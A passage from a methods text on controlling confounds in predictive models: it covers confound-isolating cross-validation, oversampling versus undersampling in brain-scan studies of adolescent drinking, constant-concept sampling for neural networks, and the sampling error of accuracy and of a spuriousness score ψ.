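Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, leave the correlation in the training data and remove it only from the test data, a method they call confound-isolating cross-validation. The test set initially contains all participants. The algorithm repeatedly removes four people, favoring those whose combination of label and confound is more common than it would be if the two were independent, until a fifth of the participants are left. The people removed form the training set.

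In one dataset, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) correlated with age at −0.67. Removing half of the participants shrank the correlation to −0.17, and it was close to zero in the final test set.

The table shows the average prediction error for three tasks, followed by the error after shuffling the labels. The confound is head motion when predicting age, and age when predicting intelligence. The CamCan scans come from 626 people and the UK Biobank scans from 9,302.

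| Method | Age, CamCan | Intelligence, CamCan | Age, UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 6.17 / 16.00 | 4.10 / 6.05 | 4.82 / 6.95 |
| Regression fitted on training data | 9.30 / 15.79 | 5.59 / 6.04 | 8.23 / 7.12 |
| Balanced test set | 6.49 / 15.21 | 4.31 / 4.60 | 5.08 / 7.26 |
| Prediction from the confound alone | 13.74 / 15.22 | 4.03 / 5.70 | 6.24 / 6.29 |

Age remained predictable in both datasets when head motion couldn't help predict it. In UK Biobank, predictions after regression were worse than with shuffled labels, probably because regression removed signal that age and motion share. For intelligence, predictions on the balanced test set were only slightly better than with shuffled labels (p = 0.06). Chyzhyk and colleagues conclude that age accounts for all of the prediction, but the test could easily have missed a small remaining effect. The test set had only about 120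 people, and the lower error with shuffled labels suggests that their scores varied less, which leaves less to predict.

This method measures how well a classifier trained on correlated data does when the concept can't help, not how well a clean classifier would do. A classifier that relies on the concept can still score well above chance. In the earlier model with κ = 0.9, the classifier that used the concept as much as the correlation justified was right on 46% of the minority group and 98% of the majority group. Its accuracy on a balanced test set would be 72%, compared with 84% for a clean classifier.

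Balancing the test set also makes the training set less balanced. With 1,000 examples and κ = 0.9, a balanced test set of 200 uses all 100 minority examples. The other 800 all follow the correlation, so the classifier trains at κ = 1. Every test set drawn this way would contain the same minority examples. Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend checking for such repetition. In their data, two test sets shared 27% to 36% of their participants, compared with 20% expected by chance.

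### Three corrections on the same data

In *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022) compared regression with two kinds of balancing. They predicted binge drinking by age 22 from scans taken at ages 14, 19 and 22. The confounds were sex and recruitment site, because drinking habits differed between men and women and between the eight sites.

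After linear regression, nonlinear classifiers could sometimes still detect a confound from the scans. Undersampling, which discards examples from the larger groups, and oversampling, which repeats examples from the smaller groups, both removed the correlation with the confounds, but the prediction of drinking stayed significant only with oversampling. Rane and colleagues chose oversampling, and their final classifiers reached 73% to 78% accuracy, averaged over drinkers and non-drinkers.

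They attribute the failure of undersampling to the loss of 100 to 250 training examples. This is plausible, but the prediction could also have failed because it had depended on sex and site. Training a classifier on a random sample of the same size, with the confounds left in, would have helped separate the two explanations. If that classifier had also failed, the lost data would have been enough to explain the result.

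Classifiers trained on seven sites and tested on the remaining one had close to chance accuracy on average, although accuracy varied a lot between sites. Oversampling had removed the correlation between drinking and site in the training data, but the classifiers still didn't generalize reliably to a new site.

### What carries over to neural networks

A constant-concept sample keeps every example with the chosen concept value, which avoids the bias that comes from searching for a subset in which the correlation disappears. Discarding examples at random to equalise the classes then leaves each class as hard as before, on average, for any classifier. This no longer holds if the choice of examples depends on something else that affects difficulty, such as an annotator's or a model's confidence.

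But the examples with the chosen value may be easier or harder to classify than the rest. In the brain-size model, the best boundary for a sample of large-brained people with equal numbers of men and women is −0.6, which classifies 84% of them correctly. When both brain sizes are equally common in each gender, no single boundary classifies more than 80% correctly. Among small-brained people, the boundary at −0.6 is right for 99% of the men but only 42% of the women, or 70% on average.

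Repeating the procedure with the other concept value can reveal the problem, but only if each classifier is tested on the value it wasn't trained on. A classifier trained and tested on small-brained people would also be right 84% of the time, so comparing the two accuracies wouldn't show the problem.

If accuracy drops, a random sample of equal size can again help explain why. It should have the same class proportions as the constant-concept sample, and researchers should test the classifiers trained on the two samples on the same examples, separately for each of the four groups. If only the constant-concept classifier does badly in a group, the missing variation in the concept is a more likely cause than the smaller training set. Drawing several random samples also shows how much accuracy varies by chance.

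One can also test the original classifier on the kept and discarded examples, as Snoek and colleagues did with theirs, but comparing only examples with the same combination of labels. If examples were discarded at random and the classifier hasn't trained on either set, its accuracy should be similar on both. A clear difference means the selection favoured easy or hard examples.

### Sampling error in accuracy and in ψ

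Even an unbiased estimate is imprecise when the minority group is small. If a classifier's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n independent examples is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy on 100 examples, the standard error is √(0.8 · 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%.

The spuriousness score ψ combines two such accuracies. Suppose two equally clean classifiers both have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is tested on its own 100 minority examples. The correct ψ is 0, but the difference between the measured accuracies has a standard error of 0.04 · √2 ≈ 0.057, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.071. Because ψ takes the absolute value, positive and negative errors don't cancel. The average absolute value of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so ψ averages about 0.06. It would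 exceed 0.14 in one comparison out of 20.

Averaging the scores over repeated experiments doesn't remove this upward bias, but averaging the signed quantity 1 − Acc_f/Acc_clean before taking the absolute value removes most of it. The sign also shows which classifier did better.

A shared test set reduces the error, because an unusually hard set of examples lowers both accuracies together. Let b be the number of examples that only the classifier under test gets right, and c the number that only the clean classifier gets right. Examples that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out:

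ψ = |b − c| / (number the clean classifier gets right)

If the clean classifier gets 80 of 100 test examples right, and exactly one of the two classifiers is right on 10 of the 100, chance alone might split these 10 examples 6 to 4, which gives ψ = 2/80 = 0.025. Sharing the test set reduces noise when the classifiers make mostly the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would differ on 32 examples on average, and sharing the test set wouldn't help.

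The table gives approximate values for two equally clean classifiers with 80% accuracy. The last column assumes that they differ on 10% of the examples.

| Minority examples | Standard error of accuracy | Average ψ, separate test sets | Average ψ, shared test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 0.02 | 0.01 |

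Strong correlations make the minority group small. Kumar and colleagues held out 2,000 test examples from each real dataset. A test set of that size would contain 200 minority examples at κ = 0.9 but only 20 at κ = 0.99. The noise in ψ therefore grows with κ if the test set has the same correlation as the training data. Since ψ can't be negative, this noise raises its average as κ grows, even for classifiers that ignore the concept. Testing on the same large minority group at every κ avoids this increase.

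A shared test set doesn't reduce the variation from training. Two clean classifiers can differ because they started from different random weights or kept different examples after random discarding. With 100 training examples, this variation may matter more than variation from the test set. To measure it, one can train several clean classifiers on different random draws and calculate ψ for each against another. The ψ of the classifier under test means little unless it is clearly larger than these values.
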